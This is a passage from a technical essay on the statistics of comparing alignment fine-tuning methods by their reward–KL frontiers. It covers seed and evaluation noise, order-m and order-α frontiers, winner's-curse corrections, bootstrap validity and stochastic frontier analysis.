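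The objection doesn't affect the example so far, because A's frontier is above B's at every positive K and the pooled hull is the same as A's. It matters when the frontiers cross. Suppose B's last model had a reward of 2.4 instead of 1.9. At K = 6, A could reach 1.80 by mixing its own models, and B could reach 1.84. The pooled hull would be at 1.92, which requires using A's 4-nat model for 60% of responses and B's 9-nat model for the rest.

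For policies this mixture is possible, because a coin flip can choose between two models trained by different algorithms. The single hull is therefore correct for measuring what a developer with both sets of models could achieve. But it is the wrong benchmark for choosing one method, because at K = 6 it would put both methods below a frontier that neither can reach alone. The higher of the two methods' own frontiers at each K is a fairer standard for that choice, and it would give B a gap of zero at K = 6.

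## Should a method be judged by its average run or its best run?

We should usually compare two methods by their average run at each setting. The best run matters more to a developer who trains several models and keeps one, but then we have to state how many runs each method gets. FDH and DEA draw the frontier through a method's highest observed points. When retraining moves those points, the frontier reflects lucky runs as well as good settings, and it favours the method with more runs.

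### Three targets

Suppose that, at some KL budget, method A's runs have a mean reward gain of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds. Method B's runs have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If rewards follow a normal distribution, a developer can expect these results:

| Runs trained | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
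| 20 | 2.19 | 2.36 |

A is better for someone who trains once. B is better for someone who can train 20 times and pick out the best model accurately. A frontier plot might be meant to show any of three things:

- **The expected result of each setting.** We average K and R over seeds and draw the frontier through the averages.
- **The expected best of m runs.** This depends on m, as the table shows.
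- **The best model the method could ever yield.** This is the edge of what any seed could produce.

A method's expected result across seeds is the best default for a research claim, because anyone who adopts the method will train with new seeds. They can't count on matching a lucky published run unless they also get its weights.

The best possible model is a poor basis for comparing methods. In the example, neither method has a finite best because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Real rewards do have a limit at each KL, but no one can search for it by retraining. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, and the best of that many normal draws would lie about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. The standard frontier model in economics nevertheless uses the best possible outcome as its target. As Simar and Wilson explain, that model places every observation inside the attainable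 set with probability one, which leaves no room for measurement error, and treats all distance from the frontier as inefficiency.

Some evidence supports the normal distribution. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models with random hyperparameters in each of three tasks, then retrained several settings of an image classifier 128 times each. Near the best settings, the variation between seeds was close to normal, with a nearly constant spread. None of the tasks was alignment fine-tuning, where occasional failed runs may break the pattern. However, failed runs affect the lower tail, so they matter little for a maximum.

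Lourie and colleagues also fit a curve to the best scores from a random search. The fitted curve separates the seed noise from the average score of the best hyperparameters and gives a confidence interval for that average. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) uses the same model and calls this average the "best attainable performance", a confusing name because a lucky run can score higher.

### Lucky seeds and lucky evaluations

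A run can rank first because its seed produced a better model or because noise in the evaluation raised its score. A developer can deploy the better model, but the gain from noise disappears when someone measures the model again.

Suppose the true reward varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each evaluation adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.22. If both sources are normal, the winner's expected lead over the average run divides in proportion to the two variances, so 80% of it is real:

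| Runs | Measured lead of the best run | Lead when re-evaluated | Lead when retrained with a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0 |

*Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* notes that unusually high outputs are desirable in themselves, but recommends against letting a few of them determine the frontier when their accuracy is unknown. Economists can rarely repeat a measurement to check it, but an alignment researcher who doubts a high point can evaluate the model again on new prompts.

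### How the upper edge misleads

If we measure every run exactly, the highest rewards we observe lie below the highest the method could yield. Suppose rewards at a given KL are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.4. The best of 5 runs then averages 2.0 and the best of 20 averages 2.29, so more runs bring the estimate closer to the limit of 2.4.

If the target is the expected result of a setting, the same upper edge is too high. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, give the general formula for the expected maximum of n independent scores:

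E[max] = ∫ v dFⁿ(v),

where F(v) is the probability that one score is at most v. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is 1.16σ above the mean for 5 runs and 1.87σ for 20. Two identical methods with 5 and 20 runs at one setting would therefore appear to differ by about 0.70σ. The method with 20 runs would have the best run 80% of the time, because each of the 25 runs is equally likely to be the best. With a σ of 2 points of accuracy, which is plausible for DPO on maths problems, the false advantage would be 1.4 points.

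On a reward–KL plot, σ should be the standard deviation of a run's height relative to the frontier, because errors in KL matter as well as errors in reward. A run can appear on the frontier because evaluation error understated its KL.

A lucky run at one β can also raise the frontier at the KL of other settings, especially where the frontier is flat. If the frontier rises by 0.01 per nat and σ is 0.1, settings 10 nats apart differ by only one standard deviation in expected reward, so a lucky run at 10 nats can set the height of the FDH frontier from 10 to 20 nats. Where the frontier rises by 0.3 per nat, runs at slightly higher KL soon exceed the lucky one. Extra runs therefore inflate the frontier most at high KL, where it is flattest, and a dense sweep may show a spurious advantage over a sparse one there.

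Plotting every checkpoint adds candidates for the best result without adding seeds. Suppose a run has reached a plateau, and 50 checkpoints have the same true height but measured heights with a correlation of 0.9. The expected maximum is √(1 − 0.9) × 2.25σ, or about 0.71σ, above the mean, which is as large as the effect of having 20 independent runs instead of 5. Since the checkpoints are equally good, the whole gain is evaluation error. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each run every 100 steps, so a method that took longer to converge had more chances of a lucky measurement.

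### Order-m frontiers

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed a frontier that depends less on extreme points. To find the *order-m frontier* at a KL budget K, draw m runs at random from those with a KL of at most K and note the highest reward. The frontier's height is the average of this maximum over all possible draws:

F_m(K) = E[max(R_1, …, R_m)], where each R_i comes from a run with KL ≤ K.

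To estimate it, sort the N observed rewards within the budget from lowest to highest, R_(1) to R_(N), and calculate

F̂_m(K) = Σ R_(j)·[(j/N)^m − ((j − 1)/N)^m].

The bracketed term is the probability that the j-th reward is the highest of m draws with replacement. The estimate is the plain average at m = 1 and approaches the FDH frontier as m grows.

Cazals and colleagues applied the input version to about 10,000 French post offices. They compared each office's labour with the expected minimum among m offices that delivered at least as much mail. With m = 30, 27% of the offices used less labour than this benchmark. The share fell to roughly 10% at m = 50 and changed little at larger m. Simar and Wilson suggest trying values such as 25, 50 and 100 and looking for the point where the share stops falling quickly.

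Alignment researchers rarely have enough runs for such large values of m. A better choice for m is the number of runs a developer can carry out. If m is 5, the frontier shows what to expect from the best of five runs. All five must be within the KL budget, because the definition draws only from those runs. If 40% of training runs exceed the budget, a developer needs to train about eight to get five.

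A more serious problem with reading m as a tuning budget is that the order-m frontier depends on how the researcher spaced the sweep, because the draws include every run with a lower KL. Suppose a method always gives a reward of 1 at 2 nats and 2 at 8 nats. If half the runs are at each point, the order-2 frontier at 8 nats is 1.75. If 90% are at 2 nats, it is 1.19, although the method is the same. Using the same values of β for both methods doesn't solve this, because equal β may give different KL. Researchers can instead compute the expected best of m separately within narrow ranges of KL, but then they need several runs in each range.

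### Order-α frontiers

The *order-α frontier* uses a quantile instead of an expected maximum. *Methodological Advances and Perspectives in Nonparametric Frontier Analysis* (Simar, 2012) defines it for a single output as the lowest level such that at least a share α of the units within the input budget are at or below it. With α = 0.9, about a tenth of the runs within the KL budget lie above the frontier.

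To see how well these frontiers resist an outlier, take ten runs within a KL budget. Nine have rewards of 1.00, 1.05 and so on up to 1.40. The tenth has either 1.45 or, because of a lucky seed or an error, 2.00:

| Frontier | Top run at 1.45 | Top run at 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Order-3 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Order-10 | 1.43 | 1.78 |
| Order-α, α = 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| FDH | 1.45 | 2.00 |

The order-m frontier still moves, and more so when m is larger, while the 0.9 quantile doesn't move. But a quantile's resistance depends on the number of runs, because with ten runs the 0.95 quantile is the maximum.

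The two kinds of frontier are closely related, because the order-α frontier with α = 0.5^(1/m) is the *median* of the best of m runs. This gives α = 0.87 for m = 5 and 0.97 for m = 20. A developer can therefore also choose α from the number of runs in the tuning budget.

### Tuning curves in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers later adopted almost the same calculation without a KL axis. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting *expected validation performance*, the expected best score among n trials, against n. Its estimator is the order-m formula applied to all the runs, with n in place of m. The paper compared two text classifiers using 50 trials of each, and, as with methods A and B, the ranking depended on the budget. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets up to about 10 trials, and a neural network had the higher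 one for larger budgets.

Dodge and colleagues allow the random seed to count as a searched hyperparameter, so two trials may differ in setting, seed or both. Their curve also uses measured scores, so lucky evaluations inflate it. For the 20 runs in the earlier example, it would show a lead of 0.42, when the real lead was only 0.33.

Tang and colleagues proved that the estimator is too low on average and gave an unbiased alternative, which averages the maximum over every subset of n different runs. But in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), the unbiased version varied more from sample to sample and more often led to choosing the worse of two models. The original estimator had the lowest mean squared error.

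Neither estimator can make up for too few runs. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two classifiers using two different samples of 25 trials and reached opposite conclusions about whether one ever beat the other. They developed confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once. They used the median best score because its bands stay finite even when scores have no upper limit. As a tentative rule, they call the evidence strong if the two bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other method's estimate.

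### Equal budgets and fresh data

The simplest remedy is to give each method the same number of runs, checkpoints and evaluation prompts. If one method already has 20 runs at a setting and the other has 5, we don't need to train more. Tang and colleagues' unbiased formula gives the best result among five runs, averaged over all 15,504 ways of choosing five from the 20, and we can compare that average with the best of the other method's five runs. But equal numbers of runs may take different amounts of compute, and a developer with a fixed compute budget can do more runs of a method that uses less compute per run.

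Even with equal budgets, comparing best runs favours the more erratic method, as B's lead at 20 runs showed. That advantage is real for someone who keeps the best model if the variation comes from seeds, but false if it comes from evaluation error.

Researchers can remove the remaining bias by choosing on one set of data and scoring on another. Scoring on new prompts and responses removes the luck from evaluation but keeps the luck from the seed, so it works for estimating the expected best of m runs. Estimating the expected result of a setting also requires new seeds, which usually take more compute than new evaluations. Researchers can instead split their existing seeds, but using three of five for choosing and two for scoring raises the standard error of the final average from 0.45σ to 0.71σ.

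Choosing with less data also leads to worse choices. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated a choice among 13 sites of a job-training programme. Picking a site with half the data instead of all of it lowered the true effect of the chosen site by over 26% on average.

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) points out that models on the frontier in validation data may be dominated on test data. Dropping the dominated models and redrawing the frontier selects on the test data, which reintroduces selection bias. Reporting the test scores of all the chosen models avoids this.

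### Correcting the winner's score

Andrews and colleagues also show how to correct the winner's estimate without splitting the data. An option wins only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's, so the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. Their corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of this truncated distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low.

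Here is the correction for a winner with an estimated reward of 2.00 and a standard error of 0.10, assuming independent errors:

| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 1.90 | 1.97 |
| 1.95 | 1.89 |
| 1.99 | 1.32 |

The correction ranges from none for a clear winner to huge for a near-tie. The figure of 1.32 is hard to take at face value. Barely beating the runner-up is weak evidence that the winner's true value is low, but it gives little indication of how low, so the confidence interval is also very wide.

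Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first builds a very cautious interval that allows for every candidate, then applies the correction within it. With 20 candidates, the hybrid estimate in the last row could not fall below about 1.63. The method's guarantee is weaker, since the interval is reliable on average over the options that might have won, but not necessarily for each particular winner.

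They applied these methods to neighbourhoods chosen for their estimated effect on children's later incomes. Before correction, the average estimated gain was 12.25 percentile points, and the confidence intervals were 1.13 points wide on average. The hybrid method reduced the average estimate to 10.27 points and widened the intervals to 3.58. The full conditional method gave an average estimate of 8.19 points, with intervals averaging 21.46 points wide.

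For alignment methods, the quantity the correction estimates depends on whether the candidates are runs or settings. If they are runs and the standard errors cover only evaluation noise, the correction removes evaluation luck and estimates the chosen model's true reward. If they are settings and the standard errors are based on variation between seeds, it estimates the chosen setting's expected reward. With three seeds per setting, those standard errors are very rough, but the correction treats them as known. A frontier also has a winner at each KL budget, so intervals at several budgets need a further adjustment to be jointly valid.

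Even a corrected estimate describes the setting that scored highest, which may not be the method's true best setting. Andrews and colleagues distinguish the two and estimate only the first. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inference for Losers* that this bias makes league tables overstate the results of highly ranked units and understate those of low-ranked ones, so the gap between the first and last method in a table is usually too large.

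## When can a frontier be bootstrapped?

The ordinary bootstrap fails for a frontier drawn through the highest observed points, even with more data. It usually works for a curve drawn through averages over repeated runs, if there are enough runs. Economists have developed modified bootstraps that work for the first kind of frontier, but these assume a kind of data that alignment experiments don't produce.

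The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. A researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing data, with replacement, so some observations repeat and others are left out. The researcher recalculates the result on a few thousand such samples, and the spread of these results is the estimate. This works well for a mean reward over 500 prompts, because leaving out any one prompt hardly changes the mean. But a frontier depends on only a few points, so a resample that contains them all reproduces it exactly.

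### The spike at the top

Suppose we have n runs at the same KL and want to know the highest reward the method could yield. A resample misses the best run with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so it contains that run with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 67% for 5 runs and 64% for 20, and it approaches 63.2% as n grows. The highest reward in a large resample is therefore:

| Highest reward in the resample | Probability |
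|---|---|
| The sample's best run | 63% |
| The second best | 23% |
| The third best | 9% |
| A lower one | 5% |

*Bootstrap Estimation for Nonparametric Efficiency Estimates* (Wilson and Simar, 1995) uses this example to explain why the method fails. The best observed run falls short of the true limit by an amount that varies continuously, so the probability that the shortfall is exactly zero is zero. The bootstrap uses the sample's best run as the limit, which makes the shortfall exactly zero in 63% of resamples.

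The resulting intervals are wrong even in huge samples. To get a 95% interval for the limit, we would add to the best observed reward the shortfall that 95% of resamples do not exceed. By the table, that shortfall is the gap between the best run and the third best. If rewards are spread evenly below the limit, this interval contains the limit only 75% of the time, however many runs we have.

The same spike appears in both standard frontiers. At a given KL, a single run usually sets the height of the FDH staircase, and about 63% of resamples include that run and leave the height unchanged. Two runs usually set the height of the DEA hull, and about 40% of resamples include both.

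The order-m and order-α frontiers avoid the problem. Simar and Wilson note in their 2026 survey that the standard bootstrap is valid for them as long as m or α stays fixed while the sample grows. But the sample has to be large compared with m. With 20 runs and m = 5, the top run still has a weight of 23% in the order-m estimate.

### Smoothing the gaps

Simar and Wilson (1995), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Efficiency Scores*, the working paper behind an article of 1998, proposed resampling the inefficiency scores instead of the points, and adding a little noise. Their version uses ratios of inputs. For vertical gaps on a reward–KL plot, the steps would be:

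1. Fit the frontier F̂ and compute each run's gap, F̂(K) − R.
2. Draw n gaps with replacement and add a small normal error, with standard deviation h, to each.
3. If the result is negative, reverse its sign.
4. Shrink the new gaps slightly towards their mean, because the added noise has increased their variance.
5. Place a new run at each original K, below F̂ by one of the new gaps.
6. Refit the frontier to the new runs and measure the original run's gap to it.

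The noise removes the spike because new runs no longer land exactly on the old frontier. Without the *reflection* in step 3, about half of the smoothed distribution near zero would fall beyond the frontier, and the method would underestimate how many runs lie close to it.

The refitted frontier is never above F̂, just as F̂ is never above the true frontier if there is no measurement error. We can therefore use the drop from F̂ to the refitted frontier to estimate the drop from the true frontier to F̂. If a run's measured gap is g and its average gap in the bootstrap is ḡ, the estimated bias is ḡ − g and the corrected gap is 2g − ḡ. To get an interval, we subtract twice the estimated bias from every bootstrap gap and take the middle 95% of the results. Subtracting the bias once would centre the interval on g, which is biased.

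Simar and Wilson applied their version to 19 electric utilities. A score is the share of its inputs that a utility would need if it were fully efficient:

| Utility | Measured score | Corrected score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83–0.89 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86–1.05 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92–0.97 |

Utility 2 ranks above utility 13 before the correction and slightly below it afterwards, though its interval is far too wide to determine the order. Seven other utilities also had a measured score of 1, and the correction lowered their scores to between 0.92 and 0.95. All three intervals are flawed because they extend above the measured score, which the true score can't exceed if there is no measurement error. Wilson and Simar discard bootstrap values above the measured score.

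The correction also depends on h. When Wilson and Simar reduced h from 0.053 to 0.016 in data on 70 educational organisations, the average estimated bias fell from 0.046 to 0.032. The 1995 method also assumes the same distribution of inefficiency everywhere along the frontier. A version from 2000 relaxed this assumption, but neither version came with a proof that its intervals become correct in large samples.

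### Drawing fewer points

Kneip, Simar and Wilson gave two methods with such a proof in *Asymptotics and Consistent Bootstraps for DEA Estimators in Non-parametric Frontier Models* (2006; journal version 2008). The simpler one is *subsampling*, which draws only m points from the n, where m is n raised to some power below 1. As n grows, m becomes a smaller share of it, so the spike shrinks, but slowly. With m = n^0.8, a subsample contains the top point 43% of the time for n = 20, 33% for n = 100 and 22% for n = 1,000.

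A frontier built from a subsample of m runs has a larger error than one built from all n, so we scale the subsample errors down. For DEA with one input and one output, the factor is (m/n)^(2/3). Suppose we have 100 runs and draw 40 each time. At K = 5, the full frontier is at a reward of 2.00 and the run we are measuring is at 1.70, so the measured gap is 0.30. The subsample frontiers are on average 0.08 below the full one, and the middle 95% are between 0.02 and 0.20 below it. Multiplying by 0.4^(2/3), or 0.54, gives an estimated bias of 0.04 and a range of 0.01 to 0.11. The corrected gap is therefore 0.34, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.41. The interval can't include gaps smaller than the measured one, because no subsample frontier is higher than the full one.

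The results depend heavily on m. In simulations with one input and one output, Kneip and colleagues got good coverage when the power was near 0.8, for samples of 25 to 800. With two inputs and two outputs, the best power was 0.65–0.70, and they warn that a poor choice can be catastrophic for coverage. Simar and Wilson's 2013 guide describes a later rule, which is to compute the interval for a range of values of m and choose the value around which the interval changes least.

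Their second method smooths the frontier as well as the gaps. DEA's error depends on how sharply the true frontier curves, but the estimated frontier is made of straight segments, which have no curvature. DEA estimates computed from data generated from it therefore have the wrong errors. The method corrects this by taking the estimated frontier's shape over a wide range and shrinking it into a narrow one while preserving the overall curvature. In simulations, its intervals usually contained the true value less often than they should have, but the choice of tuning parameter mattered less than in subsampling. *A computationally efficient, consistent bootstrap for inference with non-parametric DEA estimators* (Kneip, Simar and Wilson, 2009) replaced this method with a simpler one, which draws points far from the frontier in the naive way, because that causes no problems there, and draws points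 near it from a uniform distribution.

### How fast the error shrinks

With one input and one output, the FDH frontier's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the DEA frontier's error in proportion to n^(−2/3). Halving the error takes four times as many points for FDH and 2.8 times as many for DEA.

A rough argument explains both rates. For FDH to be within ε of the true frontier at some K, a point must lie within about ε of the frontier point at K in both KL and reward. That region has an area of about ε², so we can expect a point there once nε² is about 1, which gives an error of about n^(−1/2). DEA can use two points further away, joined by a straight line. If they are a distance w apart, the line falls below a smoothly curved frontier by about w². The points can come from a region of width w and height w², which has area w³. Setting nw³ to 1 gives an error, w², of about n^(−2/3).

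These rates are unusually good for frontier estimation. According to Simar and Wilson, an FDH estimate from 1,000 firms with five inputs and outputs in total is only about as precise as an ordinary parametric estimate from 16 firms. But even these rates require points close to the frontier at every K. If a sweep uses four values of β, additional seeds add runs at those four settings but none between them.

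### Averages of scores

Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2015) showed in *When Bias Kills the Variance* that ordinary statistical methods often remain invalid even after averaging many scores. Every score uses the same estimated frontier, which is too low at every point, so all the gaps are too small and averaging doesn't remove the bias.

The standard error of the average shrinks as n^(−1/2). For FDH with one input and one output, the bias shrinks at the same rate. If the bias equals one standard error with 25 points, it will still be about that large relative to the standard error with 2,500, and a nominal 95% interval will contain the true mean only 83% of the time. For DEA, the bias shrinks only slightly faster than the standard error. Their ratio falls as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many points.

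The remedy is a form of jackknife, a method that estimates bias by recalculating a result from part of the data. It splits the sample in half at random, scores each half against its own frontier and compares the average with the original one. For DEA with one input and one output, the estimated bias is

(average from the halves − average from the full sample) / (2^(2/3) − 1).

If the mean gap is 0.30 in the full sample and 0.27 in the halves, the estimated bias is −0.03/0.59 = −0.05, and the corrected mean gap is 0.35. Averaging over many splits makes the correction less noisy.

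Without the correction, scoring each method against its own frontier tends to make a method with few runs look better tuned than it is.

### Why an alignment sweep is different

All these repairs assume that the points are random draws from a population of firms, and the full-frontier methods also assume that every point is attainable. In an alignment sweep, the experimenter chooses the values of β, may repeat some with new seeds, and measures every run with error.

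Resampling all the runs together would treat β as random, although the experimenter chooses it. In a sweep with four values of β and one run at each, only 9% of resamples would contain all four values. The rest would omit at least one, which adds variation unrelated to seeds or prompts.

Measurement error is worse, because it can reverse the direction of the bias. The repairs raise the observed frontier because they assume it is too low. But if 20 runs have the same true reward and differ only by evaluation noise with standard deviation σ, the highest observed reward is already 1.87σ too high on average. Subsampling 11 of the runs without replacement and applying the FDH scaling would raise the estimate by about another 0.2σ. Real differences between seeds cause the same problem if the target is a setting's expected result.

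### Resampling the experiment

A better bootstrap for a sweep imitates the way the researcher produced the data. The settings stay fixed, and each repetition goes as follows:

1. For each setting of each method, draw runs with replacement from that setting's own runs. A run brings all its checkpoints with it.
2. Draw one list of prompts with replacement, and use it for every run of every method and for the reference model.
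3. For each run and prompt, draw responses with replacement, keeping each response's reward together with its log-ratio.
4. Compute each run's R and K, average these pairs within each setting and redraw each method's curve through the averages.
5. Record the difference between the curves at the KL values of interest.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an interval at each KL. A claim about a whole range of KL needs wider bands.

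Using the same list of prompts for every method lets the difficulty shared across methods cancel when they are compared, and keeping R and K together preserves any correlation between them across seeds.

Step 3 counts some noise twice, because noise in the responses already contributes to the differences between prompt averages. The effect is usually small. For example, suppose one model's KL is estimated from 512 prompts with ten responses each, and the standard deviation is 3 nats between prompts and 3.6 nats within them. Step 3 then raises the standard error from 0.142 to 0.150 nats. A researcher who wants to generalise to new prompts can skip step 3, while one who cares only about this particular list of prompts should skip step 2 instead.

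### Ties at the maximum

Even this bootstrap can fail if redrawing the curve involves picking the highest setting. Suppose two settings at about the same KL have the same true mean reward, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The higher of the two estimates exceeds the true mean by 0.56σ on average. But in any one dataset, one setting comes out ahead by chance, and the bootstrap treats that lead as real. Its estimate of the bias therefore averages only 0.23σ, about 41% of the true bias. More runs make σ smaller but leave this percentage unchanged.

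*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2019) shows that when estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum of two numbers is not differentiable where they are equal, so the bootstrap fails when two settings are tied. If one setting is clearly better, the maximum depends only on that setting and the bootstrap works. In practice, the bootstrap is also unreliable for near-ties, where the difference between two settings is similar in size to its standard error. Near-ties are most likely at high KL, where the frontier is nearly flat.

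An FDH staircase is also difficult to bootstrap when a setting's average KL is close to the KL budget. The setting falls inside the budget in some resamples and outside it in others, so the staircase's height at the budget jumps.

The simplest solution is to avoid taking a maximum. We can join the averages for each setting in order of β, or fit a smooth curve with two or three parameters. Both give a height that changes smoothly with the data, as long as neighbouring settings have clearly different KLs. Alternatively, we can choose the settings with one group of seeds and estimate their rewards with another.

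If we need the maximum itself, we can adjust the bootstrap as Fang and Santos do. We list the settings that could plausibly be the best, for example those within two or three standard errors of the top. In each resample, we subtract each listed setting's original average from its resampled average and keep the largest difference. When two settings tie exactly and both are on the list, this gives the correct bias of 0.56σ. If a listed setting is somewhat worse than the best, this method overstates the bias.

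### Three to five seeds

The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of runs. With one run per setting, step 1 draws the same run every time, so the resamples contain no variation between seeds. The resulting interval accounts only for evaluation noise, even with 10,000 resamples.

Bootstrapping three runs gives 27 equally likely ordered draws, so the probability of drawing the lowest run all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for the setting's mean reward extends from the lowest run to the highest. If rewards are distributed symmetrically, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the "95%" interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. With five runs and normally distributed rewards, it contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time. An ordinary t-interval has the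 right coverage for normal data, but with three runs it extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

Pooling the runs' deviations from their setting averages, as when estimating σ, helps more than drawing extra resamples. Multiplying each deviation by √(n/(n − 1)), or 1.22 for three runs, corrects for runs lying closer to their own average than to the true mean. Ten settings with three seeds each then give 30 pairs of deviations to resample from instead of three. If training is less stable when β is small, pooling only neighbouring settings is safer, though it leaves fewer pairs.

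## Can inefficiency be separated from noise?

Researchers can separate inefficiency from noise only if they know something about at least one of them. Economists usually assume the shape of the distribution for each. Alignment researchers can instead measure the noise by repeating runs and evaluations, but they seldom have enough settings to learn how inefficiency is distributed.

FDH and DEA treat the whole gap between a point and the frontier as inefficiency. *Stochastic frontier analysis*, which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt and also Meeusen and van den Broeck proposed in 1977, splits the gap in two:

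R = f(K) + v − u.

Here f(K) is the frontier. The inefficiency u can only lower a point, but the noise v can raise or lower it, so points may lie above the frontier. The most common version assumes that v is normal with standard deviation σ_v and that u is *half-normal*, meaning the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. Economists usually fit the model to the logarithm of output, but reward gains can be zero or negative, so here the model has to use them without taking logarithms.

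### How skewness separates them

Nobody observes v or u. Even with the frontier known, we would see only the residual e = v − u. But noise is symmetric and inefficiency has a tail on one side, so more inefficiency makes the residuals lean further downwards. In the half-normal case,

third central moment of e = −0.218·σ_u³

variance of e = σ_v² + 0.363·σ_u².

A researcher can fit an ordinary regression curve through the points, solve the first equation for σ_u, and then the second for σ_v. Raising the curve by the average inefficiency, 0.798·σ_u, gives the frontier. Most software instead uses maximum likelihood, which relies on the same asymmetry.

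The asymmetry is often slight. If σ_u and σ_v are both 0.3, inefficiency accounts for only 27% of the variance of the residuals, and their skewness is −0.14, where zero means symmetric. The probability that a sample's skewness has the wrong sign by chance is then roughly 40% with 20 points, 30% with 100 and 4% with 1,000.

When that happens, the first equation has no positive solution, and maximum likelihood normally gives σ_u = 0. The fitted frontier is then just the regression curve through the middle of the points, and every run scores as fully efficient, which a researcher could mistake for good tuning. The problem is less common when inefficiency dominates noise. If σ_u is three times σ_v, the skewness is −0.67, and a sample of 20 points has positive skewness only about 10% of the time.

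### Estimating one run's inefficiency

In 1982 Jondrow and colleagues showed how to estimate u for a single point. Given the residual, u follows a normal distribution with the part below zero cut off, and its mean is

E[u | e] = μ* + σ*·φ(μ*/σ*)/Φ(μ*/σ*),

where μ* = −e·σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_v²) and σ* = σ_u·σ_v/√(σ_u² + σ_v²). φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability.

With σ_u = σ_v = 0.3, σ* is 0.21. A run 0.2 below the frontier has μ* = 0.1 and an expected inefficiency of 0.21. A run 0.2 above it has μ* = −0.1 and an expected inefficiency of 0.14. The two runs are 0.4 apart, but their expected inefficiencies differ by only 0.07.

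This is appropriate with so much noise, since most of the gap is probably luck. Under the model's assumptions, the lower run has only a 65% chance of being the less efficient one. The estimate also never reaches zero. Even a run 0.6 above the frontier has an expected inefficiency of 0.10, because the model implies that luck raised its reward by more than 0.6.

If every point has the same noise, the shrinkage doesn't help with ranking. A lower residual always means a higher estimated inefficiency, so the order of the runs doesn't change. *Efficiency measurement in the stochastic frontier model* makes this point against advocates of the method.

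The order can change if some points are noisier than others. Suppose one setting has nine runs that average 0.30 below the frontier, and another has a single run 0.35 below. If σ_u is 0.3 and the noise in one run is also 0.3, the first setting's expected inefficiency is 0.27 and the second's is 0.25. The first setting now ranks as less efficient despite its smaller measured shortfall, because averaging nine runs makes that shortfall less noisy. This is sensible for estimating u but would be a strange way to rank settings, and a proper ranking needs confidence sets for the ranks anyway.

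### How much the assumed shapes matter

Meeusen and van den Broeck assumed an exponential distribution for u instead of a half-normal one. Here are the estimates under both assumptions, with the same average inefficiency (0.24) and σ_v = 0.3:

| Residual | Half-normal u | Exponential u |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| −0.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| +0.2 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The differences are modest, but this comparison holds the average inefficiency fixed. When researchers fit the two versions to real data, the estimated average usually changes, and the frontier moves with it.

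Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, show how to check how far the assumptions can be wrong before a conclusion fails. They let the true densities of noise and inefficiency differ from the assumed ones by up to a chosen amount, then calculate the lowest and highest efficiency possible within that limit. We can bound u in the same way. If the noise density may be off by 10% of its peak, and the half-normal shape is exactly right, the estimate of 0.21 widens to a range of 0.16 to 0.27, and the estimate of 0.14 to a range of 0.07 to 0.26. The ranges overlap so much that the 0.07 difference between the runs could easily come from the assumed shape of the noise.

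The problem is worse when the distribution of true inefficiency has two peaks. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2025) reports simulations of this case in which the rank correlation between true and estimated efficiency was small, and even negative in some subsamples. Alignment training could realistically produce such a distribution. If most runs succeed and a few collapse, inefficiency has one peak near zero and another far from it. The paper suggests plotting the density of the residuals as a check, which is good advice if there are enough residuals to show a second peak.

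The standard model can also get the frontier's shape wrong. Simar and Wilson point out that its frontier is the average curve moved upwards, so it follows the middle of the cloud of points and not the edge. Suppose a method's true frontier is flat at a reward of 2.0 from 8 to 12 nats, but training becomes less stable as β falls, and average inefficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.4 over that range. The average curve then falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Raising it by a constant 0.25 gives an estimated frontier that falls from 2.15 at 8 nats to 1.85 at 12, although a true frontier never falls as KL grows.

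### Less parametric versions

*StoNED*, short for stochastic non-smooth envelopment of data, estimates f without requiring a formula for it. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Zheng, Worku and colleagues, 2024) describes its two stages. The first finds the rising, concave curve that best fits the data by least squares. The second estimates the size of the noise and the inefficiency from the residuals, which determines how far to raise the curve.

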